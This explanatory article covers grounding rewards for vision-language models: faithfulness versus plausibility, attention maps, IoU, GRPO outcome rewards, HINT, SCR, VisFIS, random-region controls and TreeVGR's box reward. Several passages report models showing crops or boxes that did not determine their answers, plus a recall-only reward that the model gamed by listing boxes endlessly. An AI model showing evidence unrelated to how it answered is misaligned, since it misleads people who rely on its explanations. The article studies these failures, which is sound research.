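# Visual grounding rewards and attention-based consistency checks for vision-language models

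## What does it mean for an answer to rest on the image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about an image correctly without using the part of the image that determines the answer. Grounding rewards are meant to change this by rewarding the model during training for pointing to the right evidence, whether by drawing a box around it, zooming into it or placing its internal attention there. Attention-based consistency checks compare where a model's attention falls with the region that people, or another model, marked as the evidence. Researchers still disagree about whether the training makes answers depend on the right evidence or only improves what the model displays as evidence.

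A user might show a model a street photograph with a small green cart at the kerb and ask what colour the cart is, offering four options. The model could draw a box around a shop awning across the street and still correctly answer "green". *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both document errors of this kind in models trained to zoom into images. *CodeV* reports them in roughly half of the correct answers from two such models.

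The model could have produced "green" in several ways. It received the whole photograph along with the question, so it may have taken the cart's colour from there and drawn a box that had no effect on the answer. The answer would then rest on the image but not on the box. The model may instead have guessed from the four options, in which case the answer rests on neither. Or the awning may also be green, and the model read the colour off the wrong object. The answer would then rest on the box and be right by luck. The output looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the input, such as repainting the awning red and checking whether the answer changes to "red".

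### Four properties that come apart

The example mixes up four things a user might want. The first is a correct answer. The second is good localisation, meaning that the box, crop or attention map coincides with the evidence region, the part of the image needed to answer the question. The other two are plausibility and faithfulness, for which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a model that displays visual evidence, faithfulness means that the answer depends on the evidence displayed.

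Each property can hold while the other three fail. In every row below the cart is green.

| What the model does | Correct answer | Good localisation | Plausible explanation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes the awning, gives no reason, picks "green" at random | yes | no | no | no |
| Boxes the cart, gives no reason, picks "red" at random | no | yes | no | no |
| Picks "red" at random, then boxes a different, red cart and describes it convincingly | no | no | yes | no |
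| Mistakes a red awning for the cart, boxes it, reads "red" off it | no | no | no | yes |

The table omits the troublesome combination. A model can box the right cart, write that it has looked closely and that the cart is green, and be right about all of this, yet still have taken the answer from somewhere else. The output wouldn't show this. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a textual version, in which a separate component trained on human-written explanations produces fluent reasons for another model's decisions, with no guarantee that those reasons had anything to do with the decisions. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a convincing account of why a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the system's actual reasoning.

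They argue that an evaluation of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanation nor human labels of what the explanation ought to be, because people cannot see what the model did and their labels record what they think it should have done. This advice is awkward for work that uses bounding boxes, since an evidence region marked by annotators is such a label. Overlap with that region is a useful measure of localisation, but it does not show whether the answer depends on the region.

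The literature separates faithfulness from localisation less neatly. Liu and colleagues require that a faithful zooming model's text and crops both causally affect the answer, and that each contain enough information to derive the correct answer. The causal requirement matches Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of faithfulness. The information requirement is closer to localisation, since a crop can contain everything needed and have no effect on the answer. Hou and colleagues count a crop as faithful if a separate judge model finds a queried object in it, which is also localisation. They recognise the difference, and ran another test in which they tampered with the crops.

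Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so someone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think a yes-or-no verdict is useless in practice. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. One should not expect faithfulness to show up in accuracy, either. Liu and colleagues plotted their measures of crop quality against the accuracy of several models and found no consistent relationship.

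### How a picture enters the model

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projection module and a language model (Wu and Xie, *V**, 2023). The encoder divides the image into a grid of small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. The projection module converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The resulting visual tokens are in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question.

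Wu and Xie's own system scales every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Its encoder uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each image becomes 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens. Small objects can lose much of their detail in this process. A photograph 2,246 pixels wide shrinks about tenfold, so a cart 60 pixels wide becomes about 6 pixels wide. That is less than half the width of a patch, and the cart shares its one token with the road around it. If the model instead receives a 200-pixel square crop around the cart, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the cart is about 67 pixels wide and spans nearly five patches.

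In *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by cropping the same pictures to different sizes around the objects in question and testing four models of the time on them. Accuracy fell as the images grew, because shrinking a larger image to a fixed size destroys more detail. Giving the model only the key region helped, and so did a written description of the scene. Some newer designs reduce this loss by splitting a large image into tiles and encoding each separately, but a target that fills a thousandth of the picture still has only a small share of the tokens.

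The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it must draw on the earlier tokens, visual and textual, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. Inside the model, the current position has a query vector q and every available token j has a key vector kⱼ. The weight on token j is

exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all available tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model multiplies the content of each token by its weight and adds up the results. It repeats this in many layers, and within each layer in many parallel units called heads, every one with its own queries and keys.

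### Boxes, crops and attention maps

A check needs something to compare with the evidence region, and current models offer three candidates.

The model writes a bounding box as text, with four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges. Writing these numbers brings in no new visual information, but they may still influence the words that come after them.

A crop starts with the same four numbers, which the model puts in a call to a zoom tool. A program cuts out and enlarges that part of the image, then returns it to the model as new visual tokens. One of the rollouts (complete responses sampled from a model) that Hou and colleagues print concerns the colour of a pair of slippers on a boat. The photograph measures 2,251 by 1,500 pixels. The model cut out a strip of 200 by 100 pixels, about 0.6% of the picture, doubled its size and answered "blue". The tokens of the full photograph stay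 in the context, so a model that zooms always has at least two views to answer from. This makes interventions harder to interpret. If someone swaps the crop for a patch of sky and the answer stays the same, the model did not need the crop, but it may have used it the first time and found the colour in the full photograph the second time.

A researcher can make an attention map even if the model displays nothing, by taking the weights that one generated token, such as "green", places on the 256 visual tokens and laying them over the photograph as a 16 by 16 grid. The map depends on which layers and heads the researcher includes. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) contains maps of the same images averaged over all heads, over the 20 heads most involved in retrieving visual information, and over all heads except those 20. The retrieval heads alone preserve the attention on the evidence. When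 they are masked, that attention is lost, and the model still produces fluent sentences, but they no longer fit the picture. Researchers have long disputed how far, if at all, attention weights explain an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a heat map is a claim about what mattered and that such claims need testing.

### Measuring overlap

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

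Suppose the evidence region is a square 100 units wide and the model draws a square of the same size, shifted 50 units to the right. Each square has an area of 10,000 square units. They overlap by 50 × 100 = 5,000 square units and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so the IoU is only 1/3, although many people would call the model's box half right.

If the model draws a box around an entire image of 1,000 by 1,000 units, the box contains the whole target, but the IoU is 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01. The low score is useful because such a box doesn't show where the target is. If the score measured only whether the box contains the target, this box would receive the maximum, and a model in training could earn that score without locating anything. Very large crops do occur in practice. In a rollout that Hou and colleagues class as unfaithful, the model is asked where a person stands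 in relation to a recycling bin. Its second crop measures 7,000 by 4,000 pixels in an image of 7,680 by 4,992, which is 73% of the picture, and the accompanying text describes it as a view that "now clearly shows both".

IoU has limitations too. A box of 50 by 50 units inside the target scores only 0.25, even though a quarter of a cart is enough to identify its colour. A box that misses the target by 10 units scores 0, the same as one at the far corner of the image. IoU also requires someone to draw the reference boxes first, and Hou and colleagues give this expense as a reason for using a judge model.

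### Why an outcome reward cannot recognise a guess

These vision-language models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model attempts a question, a program or another model compares the result with the known answer, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if a verifier finds the response equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

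A common way to turn such scores into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces it with a comparison inside a group. The model produces several rollouts for the same question, each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

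Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model keep training stable. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, Hou and colleagues dropped questions that their starting model already answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

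With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for the cart example and two correctly answer "green", which is also the average result of blind guessing among four options. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If one correct rollout boxed the cart and the other boxed the awning and guessed, both receive 1.73 on every token, including the coordinates of the awning. A third rollout that boxed the cart perfectly but misread its colour receives −0.58 on every token, including the cart's coordinates.

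An outcome reward can still encourage grounding. If rollouts that find the cart are right 90% of the time and the others 25%, the grounded ones collect more reward over thousands of questions, and training will favour them. This effect weakens when the full photograph already shows the colour, or the wording of the question suggests it, because careless rollouts then earn nearly as much reward as careful ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that easy questions are the main cause of poor grounding for this reason. They also point out that the usual rewards for zooming models give extra credit for the presence of a crop, whatever it contains. Hou and colleagues hypothesise a similar explanation. A grounding reward adds a term to the score that depends on what the model boxed, cropped or attended to.

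### V* and HR-Bench

Nearly all the work on zooming models uses the same two tests, because both involve finding small targets in large pictures. Wu and Xie built V*Bench, usually called V*, around details that an encoder working at a fixed low resolution is likely to miss. Some questions concern an attribute of one object, such as the colour of the slippers. Others concern the spatial relation between two objects, so the evidence region has two parts and a crop around only one is not enough. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 common benchmarks in 2024 and reported that V* had the highest resolution, at 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, compared with an average of 530 by 518.

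They built HR-Bench to go further, with 200 images at 8K resolution, half with questions about a single object and half with questions about relative position. If a model scales a 7,680-pixel-wide image down to 336 pixels, an object 100 pixels across shrinks to about 4. A second version uses 4K crops around the objects in question, which makes them easier to find. The annotators picked questions that are hard to guess without locating the objects. The model answers each question several times with the answer options rotated, and its score is the average, so a preference for option A gives no advantage. Blind guessing among four options still scores 25% on average.

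The first HR-Bench scores are out of date. In 2024 the best model scored 63%, against 87% for people. Hou and colleagues' small model, with 7 billion parameters, has since scored 76% on the 4K version, 71% on the 8K version, and 85% on V*. A more lasting difference between the tests, for questions about grounding, is that V* supplies boxes around the relevant objects and HR-Bench, as Liu and colleagues note, does not. Researchers can therefore compute directly whether a crop covers the target on V*, but they need a person or a judge model to look at the crop and decide on HR-Bench.

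## What happened when earlier models were trained to look where people look?

Researchers were training models on human-marked evidence regions years before any model could zoom. These models were classifiers that did visual question answering (VQA) by scoring every answer on a fixed list and returning the highest-scoring one. By 2019, this training seemed to add eight to ten percentage points of accuracy on a difficult benchmark. A year later, researchers got the same improvement using regions chosen at random.

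### Recording where people look

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) first had to find out which parts of an image people use. They showed online workers a question and a blurred image, and the workers rubbed the mouse over any part they wanted to sharpen. The sharpened areas formed a human attention map.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. Someone counting players might sharpen two of them, answer "2" and miss a third elsewhere in the picture. In the second, workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting another person answer. In the third, they also saw the sharp original. To choose between the versions, the researchers tested the partly sharpened pictures on new people, who answered 78.7%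 of questions correctly with pictures from the second version, 75.2% with the first and 71.2% with the third. With fully sharp pictures they reached 80.0%, so the second version's maps kept nearly everything people needed to answer. The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

Das and colleagues then compared these maps with the attention maps of VQA models. They shrank each map to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the cells by attention and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the cells identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The most accurate VQA model scored 0.264, while different people's maps for the same question correlated at 0.623. A saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely and never receives the question, scored higher than the VQA model, at 0.497.

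Much of the saliency model's lead came from centre bias. People tend to ask about whatever is in the middle of a photograph, and saliency maps also give more weight to the middle. An artificial map that marked only the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, well above any VQA model. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with this centre map, the saliency model's correlation fell to −0.063 and the best VQA model's to 0.114. The VQA model was therefore using the question to some extent, but its attention matched people's only slightly.

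### A benchmark with changed answer frequencies

Models of this period could answer many questions without the image. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) report that a model given only the question scored 43.0% on the standard VQA v2 dataset, while a widely used model also given the image scored 52.0%. The training and test questions had similar answer frequencies, so a model that learned to answer "tennis" whenever a question began with "what sport" did well on both.

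Agrawal and colleagues split the same questions differently. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "what color is the" questions answered "white", and put each group entirely in training or entirely in test. In the first version of the benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most frequent answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test. In the second version, built from VQA v2, the question-only model's accuracy fell to 16.0%, and that of the model given the image as well fell to 25.0%. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA Challenge winner fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

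This made VQA-CP the obvious benchmark for models trained on human attention, since a model that relies on the image should lose less accuracy when the answer frequencies change. But anything that makes a model less likely to give the common training answers can also raise its VQA-CP score, even if it makes no better use of the image.

### How HINT and SCR worked

The two best-known methods started from a model called UpDn. An object detector first draws boxes around objects in the image and computes a feature vector for each box. UpDn then weights the boxes by attention, combines them with the question and scores the possible answers.

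Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, fine-tuned UpDn with human attention maps for about 6% of the VQA data. Their method, HINT, gives each detected box a human importance score

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in is the average human attention inside the box and E_out is the average outside it. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the box scores 0.75.

HINT next measures how sensitive the correct answer's score is to each box. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to the box's feature vector, which describes how much the score would change if the features changed slightly, and adds up the components. HINT then compares the boxes in pairs. For a question about the colour of some bananas, people's maps might rank the bananas above a produce stand while the gradients rank the stand higher. The loss then grows by the difference between the two sensitivities.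 Training adjusts the whole network to reduce this ranking loss together with the usual loss for wrong answers.

Training the attention weights directly would have been simpler, and researchers have returned to that idea with current vision-language models. Selvaraju and colleagues tried it and got 39.4% on VQA-CP, against 39.5% for plain UpDn. They argue that the layers after the attention step can produce an answer without using what the attention selects. To check, they masked boxes one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for the gradients. HINT reached 46.7% on VQA-CP and gained half a point on ordinary VQA v2.

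Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can rely on the right object and still give the wrong answer. When asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the box that most influenced that answer contained a banana. Their method, SCR, starts with six objects that probably include the evidence. One loss penalises the model if any object outside this set influences the correct answer more than the most influential object inside it. A second loss takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and penalises the model if they are more sensitive to that most influential object than the correct answer is.

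SCR raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.7% to 49.5% when people's written explanations supplied the objects, and to 49.2% with VQA-HAT maps. It still reached 48.5% when the objects came only from the nouns in each question and answer, even though these sets contained little more than half of the objects in the human-based ones. In hindsight, this result was a warning sign, and so was the breakdown by question type. With written explanations, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4% on yes/no questions, but only from 46.1% to 48.0% on the broad "other" category.

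### The random-region control

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020), the researchers retrained HINT and SCR with deliberately bad regions. For irrelevant regions, they replaced each human importance score s with 1 − s, so the parts that people had ignored counted most. For random regions, they gave every box a random score between 0 and 1, which they either kept throughout training (fixed) or redrew in every pass through the training data (variable). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs except in the published rows.

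| Method and regions | VQA-CPv2 train | VQA-CPv2 test | VQAv2 train | VQAv2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no grounding | 84.0 | 40.1 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| HINT, as published | – | 46.7 | – | 63.4 |
| SCR, as published | – | 49.5 | – | 62.2 |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
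| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 61.4 |
| HINT, variable random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, variable random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Zero-out loss, fixed 1% of data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 80.1 | 62.6 |
| Zero-out loss, varying 1% | 77.6 | 48.5 | 80.0 | 62.6 |
| Zero-out loss, all data | 75.7 | 48.2 | 79.9 | 62.4 |

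HINT gained about eight points on the VQA-CPv2 test and SCR about nine, whether they were trained on human, irrelevant or random regions. Statistical tests found no significant difference between these versions of either method (p-values of 0.3 or more). The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. Those trained on human regions agreed with the others on about 89 to 92% of the test. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because HINT and SCR with human regions also agreed with plain UpDn on 84% and 86% of the test.

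Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On their account, the extra loss disturbs what the model has learned, including the habit of giving common answers. VQA-CP rewards this because the common answers have changed. On VQAv2, where they have not, validation accuracy fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. (The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues reported there came from fine-tuning on the entire training set. Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with marked regions.)

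"No" is the more common answer to yes/no questions in VQA-CPv2's training set, and "yes" is more common in its test set, so a model will score higher there if it merely becomes less inclined to say "no". HINT's accuracy on these questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% when it was trained with the image regions people looked at, and to 67.2% with irrelevant regions.

If regularisation is enough, a method without any regions should work too. Shrestha and colleagues therefore trained the model on

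L = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

where P contains the model's scores for all possible answers and BCE, binary cross-entropy, penalises each score for its distance from a target. The first term pushes the correct answer towards 1. The second pushes every answer towards 0, including the correct one. With λ = 1, the combined penalty for a correct answer is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the model can no longer profit from full confidence. This "zero-out" loss knows nothing about the image. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it scored 48.9%, between HINT and SCR.

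The control shows that these VQA-CP gains are not evidence that the models learned to use the marked regions. Training with human regions did bring HINT's sensitivities slightly closer to human attention, with a rank correlation of 0.102, compared with 0.051 to 0.057 for HINT with random regions and 0.011 for UpDn. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers, and 80% of SCR's, the most influential box was not among the three that people had marked as most relevant.

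SCR's total scores with human and random regions were equal, but the scores differed by question type. On "other" questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones, but the random version made up the difference on yes/no questions. Correct regions may therefore have helped a little on "other" questions, where a change in the model's tendency to answer yes or no could not help, though plain UpDn scored 47.2% on the same questions.

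The fall in training accuracy is weaker evidence than the result with random regions. Shrestha and colleagues expect a properly grounded model to improve on both training and test data, but a model that stops using a shortcut that works in training should lose some accuracy there, even if it stopped because its grounding improved.

### A method that fails with random regions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) ran the random control on their own method, *VisFIS*. VisFIS trains a model to answer correctly when it receives only the boxes that people marked as important, and to be uncertain when it receives only the unimportant ones. It also pushes the model's sensitivity to unimportant boxes towards zero and aligns the sensitivities across all boxes with the human importance scores.

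Their largest gain was on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with exact evidence regions. Accuracy on a test with changed answer frequencies rose from 36.8% to 43.8%, but fell to 33.3% when the regions were random. On the corresponding VQA-HAT test, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 31.2%, but fell to 27.5% with random regions. The VQA-HAT figures cover only "other" questions, which excludes the easy gain on yes/no questions. Under these conditions, their versions of the HINT and SCR losses did no better than the baseline.

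This is good evidence that VisFIS learns something useful from human labels. But the random-label control is harsher than it was for HINT. If random labels hide the cart and the model is still trained to answer "green", it is learning from a bad example, so we should expect some loss of accuracy.

Ying and colleagues also examined four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI to see when explanations that agree with human regions accompany correct answers. They measured each explanation's faithfulness by keeping or removing its highest-ranked boxes and recording the model's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 90% of the time when agreement with the human regions was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. The researchers caution that these trends need not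 be causal. VisFIS was more accurate than the baseline, but its explanations agreed less with the human regions on average, with a rank correlation of about 0.23, compared with about 0.29 for the baseline.

### Bad labels and a lenient test

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, offered a different defence of the older methods. These models depend on an object detector. If the detector misses a cow or misidentifies it, training the model to rely on that part of the picture cannot teach it to recognise cows. In their experiments with GQA, a dataset whose questions come from annotated scenes, only 30% of training questions had all the relevant objects correctly represented in the input. The usual way of labelling boxes, by overlap alone, added to the problem by marking an average of 5.4 detected objects per question as relevant, when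 only 2.6 of them had the right content.

During training, Reich and Schultz inserted the objects that the detector had missed or misrecognised, and labelled them by content as well as position. They also ran a separate test on questions for which the detector had found all the evidence. The table shows UpDn's percentage accuracy on test questions with changed answer frequencies.

| Grounding method | Usual training, all questions | Corrected training, questions with complete evidence |
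|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Attention trained directly | 42.3 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 42.9 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 44.1 | 68.8 |

Under the usual conditions, only VisFIS beat a model with no grounding method. Under the corrected conditions, all the grounding methods did, by 1.6 to 6.3 points, and direct attention training, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless, overtook HINT. Most of the increase between the two conditions came from easier questions and better inputs, which raised the score of the model without a grounding loss by 19 points. The correction also relies on annotations that ordinary photographs lack. It shows that bad labels can hide a benefit, but it doesn't show that HINT or SCR provided one in their original experiments.

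The benchmark was another problem, because a model can evidently do well on VQA-CPv2 without using the right evidence. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that UpDn answered 36% of the benchmark's questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. They measured grounding with FPVG, which alters the objects in the input to check whether an answer relies on the relevant ones. FPVG depends on matching annotated objects to detected ones, and *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023), which introduced it, did not explore how it behaves when the annotations are ambiguous.

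They built a stricter test, GQA-AUG, by changing the evidence and keeping the question the same. If the correct answer was "cat", they changed the relevant object's features to those of a dog or a bird, which also changed the correct answer. A model that ignores the object can rarely answer correctly. UpDn scored 16.3%, and only 3.7% of the questions received a correct answer with bad grounding. After training on corrected inputs, with the answer frequencies unchanged, it scored 64.4%. GQA-AUG comes much closer than VQA-CP to testing what an answer depends on, but they edited lists of object names and attributes rather than pixels.

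### The same idea in image classifiers

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) returned to attention training in *CAMAL*, using more precise regions. Their models did not read questions or produce text. Most experiments used six image classifiers, trained to recognise pet breeds, flower species or types of breast ultrasound image. Others trained agents to play scenarios in the video game Doom.

Like HINT, CAMAL computes the classifier's attention map from gradients. It averages the attention inside a mask of the object (α) and outside it (β), then adds λ(β − α) to the usual loss, so training moves attention from the background to the object. The comparison method took its regions from CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, and these regions were often inaccurate.

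CAMAL's attention maps overlapped the true object much more than the CLIP-based method's did, with an IoU of 0.34 to 0.81, depending on the classifier and dataset, compared with less than 0.13. Hundal and colleagues tested faithfulness by blacking out pixels in order of attention and, separately, restoring them to a black image. With CAMAL, confidence fell faster as pixels disappeared, leaving 39% less area under the curve than with the CLIP-based method, and recovered faster as they returned, giving 35% more area. These tests show that CAMAL's maps are better at identifying the pixels a classifier needs, but not whether the classifier has changed what it uses. A classifier that relied on the object all along would also score badly if its map pointed at the background.

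The accuracy gains were smaller. CAMAL beat ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of classifier and dataset, by margins ranging from a fraction of a point to several points. The game-playing agents earned higher average returns, but the difference was not statistically significant. CAMAL was more accurate than the CLIP-based method in only about half of the combinations, even though that method's attention maps barely overlapped the objects.

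## How does a reward for accurate bounding boxes work?

HINT and its successors used gradients to estimate which part of an image a model relied on. Current vision-language models can write down a box, so a training program can compare the box with a labelled evidence region and reward the overlap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, trained a model called TreeVGR this way. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who built HR-Bench.)

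TreeVGR writes out its reasoning, gives coordinates for the objects it mentions, and then answers. It never receives a crop, so any benefit must come from how the coordinates influence later words or from broader effects of the training on the model.

### Two stages of training

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the first stage, which they call a cold start, the model learned to imitate 35,000 examples, each with an image, a question, reasoning that included boxes, and an answer. In 4,700 of them, the researchers inserted a random wrong box followed by the words "Wait, this box seems to be wrong", to teach the model to correct itself. They added the cold start because, with reinforcement learning alone, the model took many iterations to start finding the relevant regions.

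The second stage used GRPO on 37,000 questions with labelled evidence boxes. About 30,000 came from the training set released with V*, filtered to keep questions that were hard for the starting model. For the other 7,000, the model had to count between five and ten objects in drone photographs from VisDrone, an object-detection dataset that already had a box around every object.

### Recall and precision

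TreeVGR's total reward for a rollout is a plain sum:

R = R_acc + R_format + R_IoU

R_acc is an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0. A program checks multiple-choice answers, and a larger language model judges the open-ended ones. R_format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags. R_IoU runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect set of boxes gets the same reward as a correct answer.

Suppose a question has M evidence boxes b₁ … b_M and the model draws N boxes p₁ … p_N. The box reward is the average of two terms, which is why Wang and colleagues call it dual IoU:

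recall = (1/M) Σₖ maxᵢ IoU(pᵢ, bₖ)

precision = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ IoU(pᵢ, bₖ)

R_IoU = ½ (recall + precision)

Recall is based on the best-fitting prediction for each evidence box, and precision is based on the best-fitting evidence box for each prediction.

The question of whether a cart stands to the left of a bicycle has two evidence boxes, one for each object. Suppose the model draws three boxes. One overlaps the cart with an IoU of 0.8, one overlaps the bicycle with an IoU of 0.6, and the third is on an awning and overlaps neither. Recall is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70, precision is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.47, and the box reward is their average, 0.58. If the model adds ten more boxes on empty road, recall stays at 0.70, but precision falls to 1.4 / 13 = 0.11 and the reward falls to 0.40.

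Adding a box can never lower recall and may raise it by luck. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with recall alone learned to list candidate boxes. Its responses kept getting longer, and it never reached a final answer.

### Four rollouts with and without the box term

Four rollouts for the question about the cart's colour show what the box term changes. There is one evidence box and each rollout contains one box, so its recall, precision and IoU are equal. All four have the correct format.

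| Answer | Box IoU | Reward without box term | Advantage | Reward with box term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.8 | 2 | +1.00 | 2.8 | +1.41 |
| right | 0 | 2 | +1.00 | 2.0 | +0.16 |
| wrong | 0.8 | 1 | −1.00 | 1.8 | −0.16 |
| wrong | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 1.0 | −1.41 |

With the box term in the reward, training strongly reinforces the rollout that answered correctly and boxed the cart, but barely reinforces the one that answered correctly and boxed something else.

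But the first row doesn't show where the answer came from. Because the two rewards are added, a model that guessed the colour, or inferred it from the whole photograph, earns the same 2.8 if it also boxes the cart. Multiplying the rewards would force the model to get both right in the same rollout, but it still wouldn't show that the answer came from the boxed region.

The box term also changes which questions the model learns from. When all four rollouts answer correctly, the model learns nothing from an outcome reward alone. With the box term, if two boxes score 0.8 and two score 0, the rollouts get advantages of +1 and −1, so the model can still learn to draw better boxes from an easy question.

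### What the box term contributed

Wang and colleagues also built TreeBench, a benchmark of 405 difficult multiple-choice questions about crowded photographs. The target objects fill about 3% of the picture on average, and each has a labelled box. The table shows how TreeVGR and its partial versions performed on TreeBench, V* and MME-RealWorld-Lite, another high-resolution benchmark. The mIoU column gives the average box overlap on TreeBench, and the other columns give accuracy, all in per cent.

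| Training | TreeBench | TreeBench mIoU | V* | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 37.0 | – | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Cold start only | 39.0 | 23.4 | 76.4 | 48.4 |
| Cold start, then answer and format rewards | 38.0 | 27.2 | 87.9 | 51.6 |
| The same plus precision | 45.4 | 20.6 | 89.5 | 52.6 |
| The same plus recall | 0.0 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same plus both (TreeVGR) | 50.4 | 44.0 | 91.1 | 54.9 |
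| Answer and format rewards, no cold start | 39.0 | – | 86.9 | 46.3 |

The reported gain on V* is 16.8 points, measured from a baseline of 74.3% given elsewhere in the same work. Most of it came from training with answer and format rewards alone, which reached 87.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute that result mainly to the training questions they took from V*. Adding the box reward raised the score by another 3.2 points on V* and by 3.3 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

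On TreeBench it added 12.4 points, or about 50 of the 405 questions, which is the best evidence that the box reward helps. TreeVGR also improved HR-Bench scores from 72.1% to 77.1% on the 4K version and from 68.8% to 73.1% on the 8K version, but no ablation shows how much the boxes contributed. Its scores on two tests of diagrams and charts barely changed.

The answers may have improved because the boxes did. Wang and colleagues point out that accuracy and mIoU rise together across three models trained to reason with image regions, and that TreeVGR's wrong answers tend to have lower IoU. The relationship is clear for questions about what an object looks like, but weaker for questions that need a further step, such as working out what is to the left of a person facing the camera.

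The precision-only run fits this account less well. It gained 7.4 of the 12.4 points even though its mIoU fell below that of the model with no box reward. Wang and colleagues explain that it usually boxed only some of the relevant objects. This is plausible because mIoU seems to measure coverage, and the recall-only model has the highest mIoU in the table despite answering nothing. Still, most of the gain in accuracy did not require finding all the evidence.

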